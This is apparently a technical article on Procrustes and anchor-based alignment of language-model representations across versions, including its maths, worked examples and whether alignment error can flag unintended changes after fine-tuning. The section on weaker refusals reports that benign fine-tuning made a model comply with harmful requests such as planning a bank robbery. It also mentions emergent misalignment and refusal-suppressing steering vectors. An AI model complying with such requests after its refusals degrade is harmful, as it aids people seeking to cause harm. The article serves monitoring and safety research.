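# Procrustes and anchor-based alignment of representations across model versions, and whether it can detect unintended changes after fine-tuning

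## Model versions, internal representations and the problem of comparing them

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment compares the internal states of two neural networks. Both networks process the same set of inputs, called anchors, and the method finds the rotation that brings the internal vectors of one network as close as possible to those of the other. The mathematical problem dates from the 1960s. Language researchers later used the method to match word vectors across languages, and engineers now apply it to successive versions of recommendation and search models, as Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Embedding Models Meet*.

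Developers need such a method because they regularly adapt models to particular tasks, retrain them on fresh data, or replace them with newer ones. Software that relies on the old model's internal states can then stop working, even if the new model behaves just as well. The new model can also behave worse in a way that nobody thought to measure.

### Representations as vectors

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the input's representation at that layer. In a typical language model, the list contains several thousand numbers. The model computes a separate list for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a comparison has to specify both the layer and the position in the text.

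The vectors for n inputs form a matrix with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a representation as such a matrix. If two versions of a model process the same inputs in the same order, row 17 of each matrix corresponds to the same input.

A toy network with only two numbers per layer illustrates the difficulty. It places the sentence "The cat slept" at the point (2, 1), "The dog slept" at (3, 1) and "Interest rates rose" at (−1, −3). Rotating the points a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin moves them to (−1, 2), (−1, 3) and (3, −1). All six numbers have changed, but the two animal sentences are still 1 apart, and "The cat slept" is still 5 away from "Interest rates rose".

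A rotation in d dimensions works the same way. It is a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, and multiplying every row by Q preserves all lengths, distances and angles. Reflections satisfy the same equation, so "rotation" here includes them.

### The same function in different coordinates

Turning a layer's output doesn't change the network's behaviour if the next layer's weights are turned with it. In the toy network, suppose the next layer multiplies the two coordinates by the weights 4 and 1 and adds the results. The cat sentence at (2, 1) then gives 8 + 1 = 9. After the quarter turn moves it to (−1, 2), the old weights give −2, but turning the weights from (4, 1) to (−1, 4) gives 1 + 8 = 9 again. This works for every input because the turn and its reversal cancel, so (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, where h is the representation and W the next layer's weights. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence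 Classes* (Han, 2026) concludes that the coordinates of a representation are an arbitrary frame. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a functional symmetry generally as a change of weights that leaves the output the same on all possible inputs.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every block of layers reads from and adds to one running vector, the residual stream. A rotation Q of this vector therefore has to be carried through the whole network, and Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that this is possible. Their method multiplies the embedding matrix, which produces the first vectors, and the weights that write to the stream by Q. It multiplies the weights that read from the stream by Qᵀ, and the final output matrix undoes the rotation. The nonlinear steps inside each block then receive exactly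 the same inputs as before.

Normalisation between the blocks affects whether a rotation preserves the model's output. RMSNorm rescales a vector by its length, which a rotation does not change. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by folding both the subtraction and the learned scale factors into the neighbouring weight matrices. According to Han, the identity is only approximate where the scale factors remain separate.

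Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this operation with random rotations on a trained transformer with RMSNorm-style normalisation. The loss rose on average, but by far less than it varied between training runs with different random seeds. In the same experiments, a comparable model with ordinary LayerNorm and 1,280 coordinates had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values in a typical layer, a pattern that an arbitrary choice of axes would not produce. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. Training may therefore favour some axes even though the model's function does not depend on them. The freedom to rotate also does not extend to every layer. Within a feed-forward block, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, the symmetry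 that *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) describes is a reordering of neurons.

Subtracting one version's vectors from another's is therefore informative only if the two share coordinates. Han took the representations at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and gradually rotated them. The squared difference from the original grew to about 700,000, even though a network with suitably adjusted weights would compute the same function at every rotation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that compares relations among inputs and ignores rotation, did not change.

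Similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour either. In another of Han's experiments, a damaged language model's representations recovered to a CKA of about 0.99 with those of the intact model, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, remained 100 to 10,000 times worse. However, Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Finding behavioural changes inside a model depends on this, but the difference may be small and may be at a layer that nobody inspects.

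### Tools that depend on the coordinates

Arbitrary coordinates would matter little if nobody relied on them, but several common tools do.

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a property from a model's representations by taking a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers first used probes to study what a network encodes at each layer, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they turned them into monitors for misuse and deception that need little compute. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

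A *steering vector* is a direction that an operator adds to the representations of a running model to change its output. It is usually the difference between two averages, for example the mean representation of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes "persona vectors" of this type, which can strengthen or suppress a character trait.

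A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions, ideally one per concept. Its encoder computes how active each direction is, and its decoder adds up the active directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained such networks with up to 34 million directions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance. Researchers still dispute how far the method can be trusted. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found their conclusions hard to compare because the studies differ in assumptions and evaluation.

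All of these tools consist of directions in one model's coordinates. A probe with weights w gives wrong readings on a rotated copy of its model unless w is replaced by Qᵀw. Given Q, this replacement requires no new labels or training, and the same conversion works for steering vectors and autoencoder directions. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) similarly uses maps more flexible than a rotation to transfer a vector that suppresses refusals from one model to another.

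### Three kinds of version pair

How far the coordinates of two versions differ depends on how the second version came about.

A later checkpoint of the same training run, or a fine-tuned copy, starts from its predecessor's weights. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a modest dataset for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small addition BA, the product of two thin matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) and used it to cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. Because B starts at zero, a LoRA copy begins as an exact duplicate of the original.

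A reasonable first guess is that a model and its fine-tuned copy can be compared without any rotation. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give good evidence for this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fitted probes that separate harmful from harmless requests on eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned copies. At the last token of the request, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.9987. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) The test was easy because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from sources outside the probes' training data, scores were lower even before fine-tuning. Still, the probes would have been very unlikely to work on all 138 copies if fine-tuning had scrambled the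 coordinates.

Retraining from a new initialisation keeps the architecture and usually most of the data, but starts from different random weights, so nothing ties the new coordinates to the old. Maystre and colleagues explain that the training loss of an embedding model usually depends only on distances or dot products, which a rotation preserves, so every orientation of the vectors gives the same loss. When they retrained a film recommender on successive months of ratings, searching for similar films across versions failed until they aligned the vectors.

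By that argument, two training runs may differ by a rotation, but they may also differ in other ways. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a stronger claim about language models, which it calls the "rotation hypothesis". It claims that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, and that checkpoints of a single run do too. Its evidence comes from small models, up to Pythia-70m with about 70 million parameters.

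**Replacement by a different model.** A company that switches supplier or moves to a new model family may keep nothing from the old system. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) worked with six models from four families, with 32 to 48 layers and representations of 2,560, 3,840 or 4,096 coordinates. A square matrix cannot turn a vector of 2,560 numbers into one of 4,096, so they used a rectangular matrix, which preserves lengths and angles only within a limited subspace, and paired the layers by relative depth. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal width, paired examples and a linear relation among the requirements of Procrustes alignment, and calls these restrictions prohibitive across architectures. That is too strong for width, at least, because Alpman and Altun transferred working probes between models using the rectangular version. Only measurement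 can show whether two unrelated models arrange their inputs similarly enough to be aligned.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Fine-tuning can cause unintended changes, which are changes in behaviour or capability that the people who fine-tuned the model did not aim for. One example is the loss of refusals. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this training can weaken when users fine-tune on everyday data such as Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions with answers. They imagine a school that fine-tunes a model into an educational chatbot, trusts the original safety training, and does not notice that it has weakened. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines fine-tuning data as benign if it contains neither harmful content nor examples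 of refusal.

In a study by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to explain how to rob a bank, but after 200 steps of LoRA training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began to lay out a plan. After the same amount of training on mathematical word problems instead, it still declined. Nothing in either dataset suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. Of the study's 138 fine-tuned models, 84 complied with harmful requests more often than their originals by at least 10 percentage points. Full fine-tuning increased compliance more than LoRA did. The fully fine-tuned copies of Llama complied with 53.5% to 84.4% of harmful requests, compared with 0.7% for the original. Compliance also differed by up to 26 percentage points between runs that used the same model and dataset and differed only in their random seed. A developer therefore cannot predict the outcome from the training data alone.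 Fine-tuning can also have worse effects, such as emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task like writing insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly.

The same experiments show that drift, meaning any change in representations between versions, is by itself a poor sign of unintended change. At the last token before the answer, representations shifted in every fine-tuned copy. Even in the copies that refused as before, the median shift was 0.84 times the distance between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests. Drift is normal after fine-tuning, and most of it may be what the developer intended.

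### The two questions

The alignment error measures how well a rotation matches two model versions. It is the distance that remains between their paired representations after the best rotation. If it is close to zero, both versions arrange the anchors in the same way and differ only in coordinates, so a single matrix multiplication can transfer probes and steering vectors between them. How well a rotation matches the versions may well depend on whether the new one is a fine-tuned copy, a retrained network or a replacement.

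Alignment would detect unintended changes through what the rotation fails to match, so a low error is no longer the goal. In the bank-robbery case, the alignment error between the original Llama and its Alpaca copy would have to differ clearly from the error between the original and the copy trained on mathematics, which also changed but kept its refusals. The difference would also have to appear when the anchors are ordinary sentences, chosen by someone with no reason to suspect that refusals were at risk.

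## How Procrustes alignment with anchors works

Procrustes alignment takes two matrices of representations and returns a rotation and an error. In 1962, Hurley and Cattell named a matching problem in statistics after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to make them fit his bed. The name doesn't suit the orthogonal version of the problem well, because a rotation doesn't stretch or cut anything.

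### The procedure

To compare an old version of a model with a new one, an engineer chooses a few thousand anchors, such as sentences, and sets about a fifth of them aside for testing. The engineer runs every anchor through both versions and records one vector per anchor from each, using the same layer and token position. The old version's vectors become the rows of an n × d matrix X, and the new version's vectors become the rows of Y, in the same order.

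The token position must be chosen carefully. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared several options on four transformers and one model of a different design. In three of the transformers, the first token had the longest vector for every input because of the "attention sink", the tendency of transformers to concentrate attention on the opening token. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token's vector cannot depend on later tokens, so it summarizes the input poorly. Gabriel and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors of all tokens. Averaging also helps if the two versions split text into tokens differently, because the same position may then correspond to different text in each version.

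Next, the engineer centres both matrices by subtracting the mean row μ_X from every row of X and μ_Y from every row of Y. Without centring, a shift of all vectors in one direction would count as mismatch, because a rotation about the origin cannot undo it. The shift may still matter, since steering vectors change a model's output by this kind of movement. It therefore makes sense to record the mean shift, μ_Y − μ_XQ, separately once the rotation Q is known.

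Plain Procrustes alignment counts a uniform change of length as error. One alternative is to fit a scale factor together with the rotation, which Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, credits to Schönemann and Carroll (1970). Another is to divide each matrix by its overall size ‖X‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, use this normalisation to express the mismatch as an angle. An engineer looking for unintended changes should report any scale factor, because a uniform growth in activations, say by a tenth, is itself a change between versions.

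The engineer then computes the d × d matrix XᵀY. Its entry in row j and column k is large if coordinate j of the old version and coordinate k of the new one rise and fall together across the anchors. A standard routine, the singular value decomposition (SVD), factors this matrix as XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. Leaving out S gives the answer, Q = UVᵀ. According to Williams and colleagues, the amount of computation grows in proportion to nd² + d³, which is manageable for a layer with a few thousand coordinates.

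Finally, the engineer tests the rotation on the anchors set aside. The error for each is the distance between (x − μ_X)Q and y − μ_Y, with both means taken from the fitting anchors. All steps fitted to data have to exclude the test anchors. Gabriel and colleagues at first included their test anchors in a preliminary dimensionality reduction, which inflated their accuracy scores by 0.007 to 0.019.

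### Why this rotation is the best one

The squared error to minimise is

‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is ‖X‖² and not ‖XQ‖² because a rotation preserves lengths. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace as large as possible.

Substituting the SVD gives tr(QᵀUSVᵀ). Moving the last factor of a product to the front leaves its trace unchanged, so this equals tr(ZS) with Z = VᵀQᵀU. Because S is diagonal, the trace is z₁₁s₁ + z₂₂s₂ + …, a weighted sum of the singular values. Z is a product of rotations and therefore a rotation itself. Its columns have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed s₁ + s₂ + …, and it reaches that value when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = UVᵀ. The smallest possible squared error is

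‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

Maystre and colleagues credit the procedure to Peter Schönemann, who published it in 1966. Green had solved the problem in 1952, but only for matrices in which no column is a linear combination of the others. Schönemann's solution also works without that restriction, which matters for neural networks because some columns are always combinations of others when there are fewer anchors than coordinates. Ten Berge also lists solutions by Kristof, by Fischer and Roppert, and by Cliff.

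### A worked example

Take four anchors and two coordinates. The columns of X and Y already sum to zero, so centring changes nothing.

| Anchor | Old version (X) | New version (Y) | Old version after rotation (XQ) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

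The product XᵀY is [[0, 8], [−4, 0]], with singular values 8 and 4. Its SVD has U = I and Vᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], so Q = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], a quarter turn anticlockwise. Since ‖X‖² = 10 and ‖Y‖² = 16, the formula gives a squared error of 10 + 16 − 2(12) = 2. Without the rotation, the squared error would be 26, and all four anchors would contribute to it.

Anchors one and three match exactly after the quarter turn, so the whole error of 2 falls on anchors two and four, which are twice as far from the centre in the new version. This change of length would show under any rotation, but a change of direction shows only if the other anchors fix the rotation. Suppose the new version had kept the old lengths and swapped anchors two and four, putting them at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A reflection would then match all four anchors perfectly, and the error would be zero. Adding two anchors at (2, 2) and (−2,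 −2), turned like anchors one and three, would make the quarter turn the best match again. The total squared error would then be 8, all of it on the swapped anchors.

Changed anchors also affect the fitted rotation. If anchors two and four kept their length of 1 but turned 30 degrees further than the others, the best rotation would overshoot the quarter turn by about 6 degrees. Anchors one and three would then show an error distance of 0.20 even though they had only made the quarter turn. That is about half the 0.42 at anchors two and four, which had really changed. With thousands of stable anchors, the effect of these two would be negligible.

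A fitted scale factor has a similar effect. In the original example the best factor is 1.2, which lowers the total squared error from 2 to 1.6 but gives anchors one and three an error of 0.16 each.

### How many anchors

After centring, n anchors span at most n − 1 directions. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, 500 anchors therefore provide no information about at least 3,597 directions. The corresponding singular values are zero, and the SVD routine fills in the missing part of the rotation arbitrarily. Maystre and colleagues note in a proof that UVᵀ is then no longer unique. The arbitrary part doesn't affect the error on the fitting anchors, but the rotation would wrongly convert a probe whose direction lies partly outside their span.

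One remedy is to keep only the leading principal components, the directions in which the representations vary most, and to rotate within those. The limit on the number of directions still applies. Gabriel and colleagues fitted each rotation on 128 inputs, which have at most 127 informative components. They found that accuracy stopped improving beyond 200 components and at first attributed this to the models rather than to the number of inputs.

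Brain imaging has the same problem more severely, with a few hundred measurements of about 200,000 points in the brain. *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data* (Andreella and Finos, 2020) makes the answer unique by adding a second matrix to XᵀY before the SVD. If that matrix is a multiple of the identity, it pulls the answer towards no rotation, and a larger multiple pulls harder. This is a sensible default for a fine-tuned copy, which usually keeps nearly the same coordinates as its original, but there is no reason to prefer it for a network retrained from a new initialisation.

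A rotation can overfit even when there are more anchors than coordinates. In d dimensions it has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, about 8.4 million for d = 4,096, and these can fit accidental patterns in the anchors. As an extreme case, suppose there are 100 anchors whose vectors are random and unrelated between the two versions. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can carry one set almost exactly onto the other, leaving an error of about 1% of their squared length. On new anchors, the same rotation would leave an error of about 200%, as expected for unrelated vectors.

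Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, worked out how fast this bias shrinks. Halving the estimation error takes about four times as many anchors. Their upper bound implies that doubling the width may also require four times as many, though twice as many were enough in the worst case they constructed. They also propose an estimator with less bias but more random variation.

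A simpler check is to measure the error on separate test anchors. On average the error is too low on the fitting anchors and too high on the test anchors, so a small gap between the two means that the rotation has been estimated well. Repeating the fit with the rows of Y shuffled shows how large the error would be if the versions had nothing in common. Maystre and colleagues used 10,000 documents to align text-embedding models and found little gain from using more.

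### Which anchors

The alignment error is an average over the chosen anchors, and Pospisil and colleagues point out that each distribution of inputs defines a different distance. Even a large set of anchors covers few directions if they all come from a single subject. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, recommend drawing anchors from every class for classification tasks. Gabriel and colleagues showed the danger of narrow anchors when a shared space they fitted on ordinary prose failed on mathematical notation.

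Anchors serve two purposes in detecting unintended changes. Those used to fit the rotation should be varied and mostly unaffected by the fine-tuning. Others are needed to reveal the change, and these are hard to choose when nobody knows what to look for. A practical compromise is to fit the rotation on a broad mixture of texts and report the test error separately for each kind of text, because a large change in 50 anchors would barely affect an average over 10,000.

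### Unequal widths and outlier dimensions

If the two versions have different widths, the simplest solution is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) describes this method, and Maystre and colleagues use it because it leaves the original distances unchanged. Williams and colleagues also suggest reducing both versions to the same number of principal components, which loses some information but keeps thousands of weak directions out of the fit. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the error formula works without either step, since XᵀY has singular values even when it is not square.

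Outlier dimensions are a more serious problem for language models. In the middle layers of their four transformers, Gabriel and colleagues found that two principal components accounted for between 98% and 99.8% of the variance. Squared error gives such directions most of the weight, which is a drawback for detecting small unintended changes. If two directions hold 99% of the variance in both versions, the remaining directions could change completely and the error would still be at most about 2% of the total. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, regard the emphasis on large components as an advantage, because networks trained from different initialisations tend to share them.

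An engineer can leave out the tokens that cause the outliers, or remove the few largest components and report them separately. Williams and colleagues offer a gentler correction, partial whitening, which multiplies the centred X by αI + (1 − α)C^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix of X. Setting α to 1 leaves X unchanged, while setting it to 0 gives all directions equal variance. Full whitening makes directions that contain mostly noise count as much as any others, so an intermediate value is usually better. Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance instead would make the result depend on the axes, so two versions that differ only by a rotation would no longer match exactly.

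### Aligning a series of versions

A model in regular use may have dozens of versions, and the simplest approach is to align each one to a fixed reference. Maystre and colleagues did this with their monthly film recommenders, aligning every later version to the first. A new version needs only one new rotation, and earlier results stay the same. However, any peculiarity of the reference affects every comparison, and the match may get worse as later versions differ more from it.

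Another approach is to chain the rotations between neighbouring versions. If Q₁₂ maps version 1 to version 2 and Q₂₃ maps version 2 to version 3, then Q₁₂Q₂₃ maps version 1 to version 3. The product is still a rotation, but Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-way Representation Alignment*, point out that it often differs from the rotation fitted directly between the first and last versions. Williams and colleagues show that the alignment error obeys the triangle inequality, so the error between the first and last versions is at most the sum of the errors between neighbours. Twenty updates with an error of 0.1 each may add up to an error of 2, so someone who compares only neighbouring versions can miss a slow change.

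Generalised Procrustes analysis fits all versions to a common average instead of choosing one as the reference. It looks for one rotation Qₘ per version and an average G that minimise the sum of ‖XₘQₘ − G‖² over all versions. *Generalized procrustes analysis* (Gower, 1975) introduced the method, partly to avoid the difficulties of treating one set of points as fixed. The computation alternates between rotating each version onto the current average with the ordinary Procrustes solution and recomputing the average from the rotated versions. Gabriel and colleagues repeated these steps until the objective had almost stopped changing, or for at most 50 rounds.

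Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, use the same procedure under another name. A barycentre is an average, here of shapes whose orientation does not matter. They fit the rotations, apply them to new inputs, and score each input by how similar its aligned vectors are across all models. Low scores identify the inputs on which the models disagree. They note that the procedure reaches only a local minimum, so the starting point may affect the result. The solution is also not unique, because rotating the average and all versions together does not change the fit. Ten Berge removes this ambiguity by setting one version's rotation to the identity.

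With a common average, the map from version m to version k is QₘQₖᵀ, and mapping through other versions gives the same result as mapping directly. Ten versions need only ten rotations, rather than one for each of their 45 pairs, and a new version can be aligned to an existing average with one more. Achara and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by applying probes trained on one network to another. Rotations to the common average worked slightly better than separate rotations for each pair.

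For monitoring, however, a fixed and well-tested reference is probably better. Refitting the average with each new version changes the errors measured for all earlier versions, and a faulty version pulls the average towards itself, which makes its error look smaller.

### Alternatives to a rotation

Other methods for comparing two versions differ mainly in what they ignore. All the methods in the following table start from centred matrices, and the last column gives their results on the worked example.

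| Method | Formula | What it ignores | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | minimise ‖XQ − Y‖² over rotations Q | rotations and reflections | error 2 |
| Linear map | minimise ‖XW − Y‖² over all matrices W | any invertible linear change of X | error 0 |
| Ridge map | minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖² | rotations of X, and other linear changes in part | error 0.99 for λ = 1 |
| Permutation matching | minimise ‖XP − Y‖² over reorderings P | the order of the neurons | error 18 |
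| Linear CKA | ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match |
| Relative representations | r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)) | rotations, reflections and the lengths of vectors | no difference |

An unconstrained linear map, W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, can stretch some directions more than others. In the example, it doubles the length of anchors two and four, which hides the change completely. Its error on the anchors used for fitting is never higher than a rotation's, but a low error is weaker evidence that the representations match. When the representation's width is at least the number of anchors, a linear map can usually fit any two sets of anchor vectors exactly. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result: under the same condition, a similarity score that is unaffected by all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between representations.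 A ridge map, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, limits the problem by penalising large weights.

Unconstrained linear maps sometimes transfer representations between unrelated models better than Procrustes does. Gabriel and colleagues measured how often a mapped vector was closest to the other model's vector for the same input. In the middle layers, unconstrained maps succeeded for 56% to 67% of inputs, compared with 26% to 40% for generalised Procrustes within 100 principal components. At the final layer, Procrustes did better, with 91% against 82% on the same inputs. A rotation therefore seems too strict for the middle layers of models from different families, but a good fit from an unconstrained linear map there would be weak evidence that two model versions are alike.

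Permutation matching is stricter than rotation because it can only pair each neuron in one version with a neuron in the other. Williams and colleagues describe how to find the best pairing by solving the linear assignment problem, which means matching the items in two lists so that the total mismatch is smallest. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) extends this method to networks with different numbers of neurons. Permutations suit feed-forward layers but are too rigid for the residual stream. In the example, no reordering can reproduce the quarter turn, because the turn also changes a sign.

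CKA builds an n × n table of similarities between anchors for each version, K for the old one and L for the new, and measures how well the tables agree:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)), with HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

HSIC is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, and H is the matrix that centres the tables. If the similarities are dot products, this reduces to the linear formula in the table above. Linear CKA and Procrustes use the same singular values of XᵀY. Procrustes sums them, while CKA sums their squares, which gives even more weight to the largest components. CKA needs no fitted map and works for unequal widths, but it cannot convert a probe, and its single score does not show which anchors changed. With fewer anchors than coordinates, it also needs a bias correction, as Klabunde and colleagues explain.

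Moschella and colleagues introduced relative representations, which use the anchors as a coordinate system. This method replaces each input's vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors. Rotating all of a version's vectors together doesn't change these similarities, but shifting them does, so centring matters here too. Moschella and colleagues tested the method on about 20,000 English words in two independently trained collections of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. With 300 random anchors, a word's nearest match in the other collection was usually the word itself. Later work, such as *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026), adjusts both the anchors and the similarity measure.

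Relative representations don't require fitting a rotation, so they can't overfit one. But each number depends on a single anchor. If the new version represents anchor 17 differently, the seventeenth number changes for every input, including inputs whose own vectors stayed the same. Cosines also discard length, so they don't detect the change in the worked example at all. Existing probes don't work on relative representations either, so new ones must be trained.

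## What theory says a rotation can match and what it hides

Rotations preserve dot products, so a rotation can match two versions exactly only if every pair of anchors has the same dot product in both. Conversely, if all the dot products agree, some rotation aligns the anchors with zero error. In practice the dot products agree only roughly, and Maystre and colleagues prove an upper bound on the alignment error in that case.

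### A bound on the alignment error

Suppose n anchors have representations x₁, …, xₙ in the old version and y₁, …, yₙ in the new one, each with d coordinates. If the squared difference between the dot products xᵢ·xⱼ and yᵢ·yⱼ, averaged over every pair of anchors i and j, is at most δ², then after the best rotation the squared distance between each xᵢ and its yᵢ averages at most √(2d)·δ. The theorem holds regardless of the models or their training, and it doesn't require centring.

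The proof uses the two n × n tables of dot products, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.

1. Each table has a symmetric square root. The rows of K^(1/2) have the same dot products as the rows of X, so they are the same vectors up to a rotation (after padding X with zeros to n columns). The same holds for L^(1/2) and Y. The squared error after the best rotation is therefore at most ‖E‖², where E = K^(1/2) − L^(1/2). A lemma shows that a rotation of the original d coordinates is enough to achieve this.
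2. An inequality by Powers and Størmer, which Kittaneh later extended, limits the singular values of E. The square root of the sum of their fourth powers is at most ‖K − L‖.
3. Both tables have rank at most d, so E has at most 2d nonzero singular values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their squares, which is ‖E‖², is at most √(2d)·‖K − L‖.
4. Since ‖K − L‖ is at most nδ, dividing by n gives the bound.

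For vectors of length 1, a squared distance of 2 means the paired vectors are perpendicular, as unrelated vectors usually are. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.32 at d = 512, which guarantees an average cosine of at least 0.84 between paired vectors. At d = 4,096, a common width for large language models, the bound rises to about 0.91 and guarantees an average cosine of only 0.55. Lowering the bound to 0.1 at that width would require a δ of about 0.001.

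The guarantee weakens with width because random unit vectors become almost perpendicular in many dimensions. At d = 4,096, corresponding dot products in two unrelated versions would differ by only about √(2/d) = 0.022. A δ of 0.01 is therefore almost half the difference expected between unrelated versions at that width, compared with about a sixth at d = 512.

The bound has to depend on width, because Maystre and colleagues give an example that reaches it exactly. In the old version, each axis has two anchors at the same point. In the new version, one anchor of each pair is on the opposite side of the origin. With 4,096 axes and 8,192 anchors, no rotation reduces the average squared distance below 2, yet δ is only 0.022.

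Real representations are usually far from this worst case, and Maystre and colleagues measured errors well below the bound for text-embedding models. An engineer can also apply the theorem to only the leading r principal components, which replaces d with r in the bound. With r = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.14, but it covers only those components. Earlier bounds depend on the smallest singular value of X, so they become useless if the anchors barely vary in even one direction.

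### When training fixes the dot products

The loss largely determines whether two training runs produce similar dot products. Identifiability theory studies how far perfect training on unlimited data would determine a model's representations.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved the main result for next-token prediction. The theorem covers models that compute a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for each possible output, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). In GPT-2, f(x) is the final representation of the text so far, and g(y) is token y's vector in the output matrix.

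Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities on all inputs. For any two tokens a and b, the logarithm of their probability ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)), so this number must be equal in both models. Take d pairs of tokens and let the differences g(a) − g(b) be the columns of a matrix, G for the first model and G′ for the second. Then G′ᵀf′(x) = Gᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

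The invertibility requirement, known as the diversity condition, needs at least d + 1 possible outputs with vectors whose differences span all d dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 easily satisfies it with about 50,000 tokens. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer fails it because it would need at least 513 classes.

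The proof doesn't require A to be a rotation. Doubling the first coordinate of every f(x) and halving it in every g(y) leaves all probabilities unchanged but changes the angles between representations. A final RMSNorm restricts A further. Once its scale factors are folded into the output matrix, all f(x) have the same length in both models, and a matrix that preserves the lengths of enough different vectors must be a rotation. This argument still requires exactly equal probabilities, which two real training runs never reach, and it applies only to the final layer.

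*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves an approximate result for earlier layers. The proof assumes that perfect training determines the model's output, and that the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The earlier layer's representations from two training runs then match up to a rotation and a shift, with a remaining error proportional to √(2L + L²). This factor is zero if the later layers preserve distances exactly, but already 0.46 for L = 0.1. Nelson and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to test in practice.

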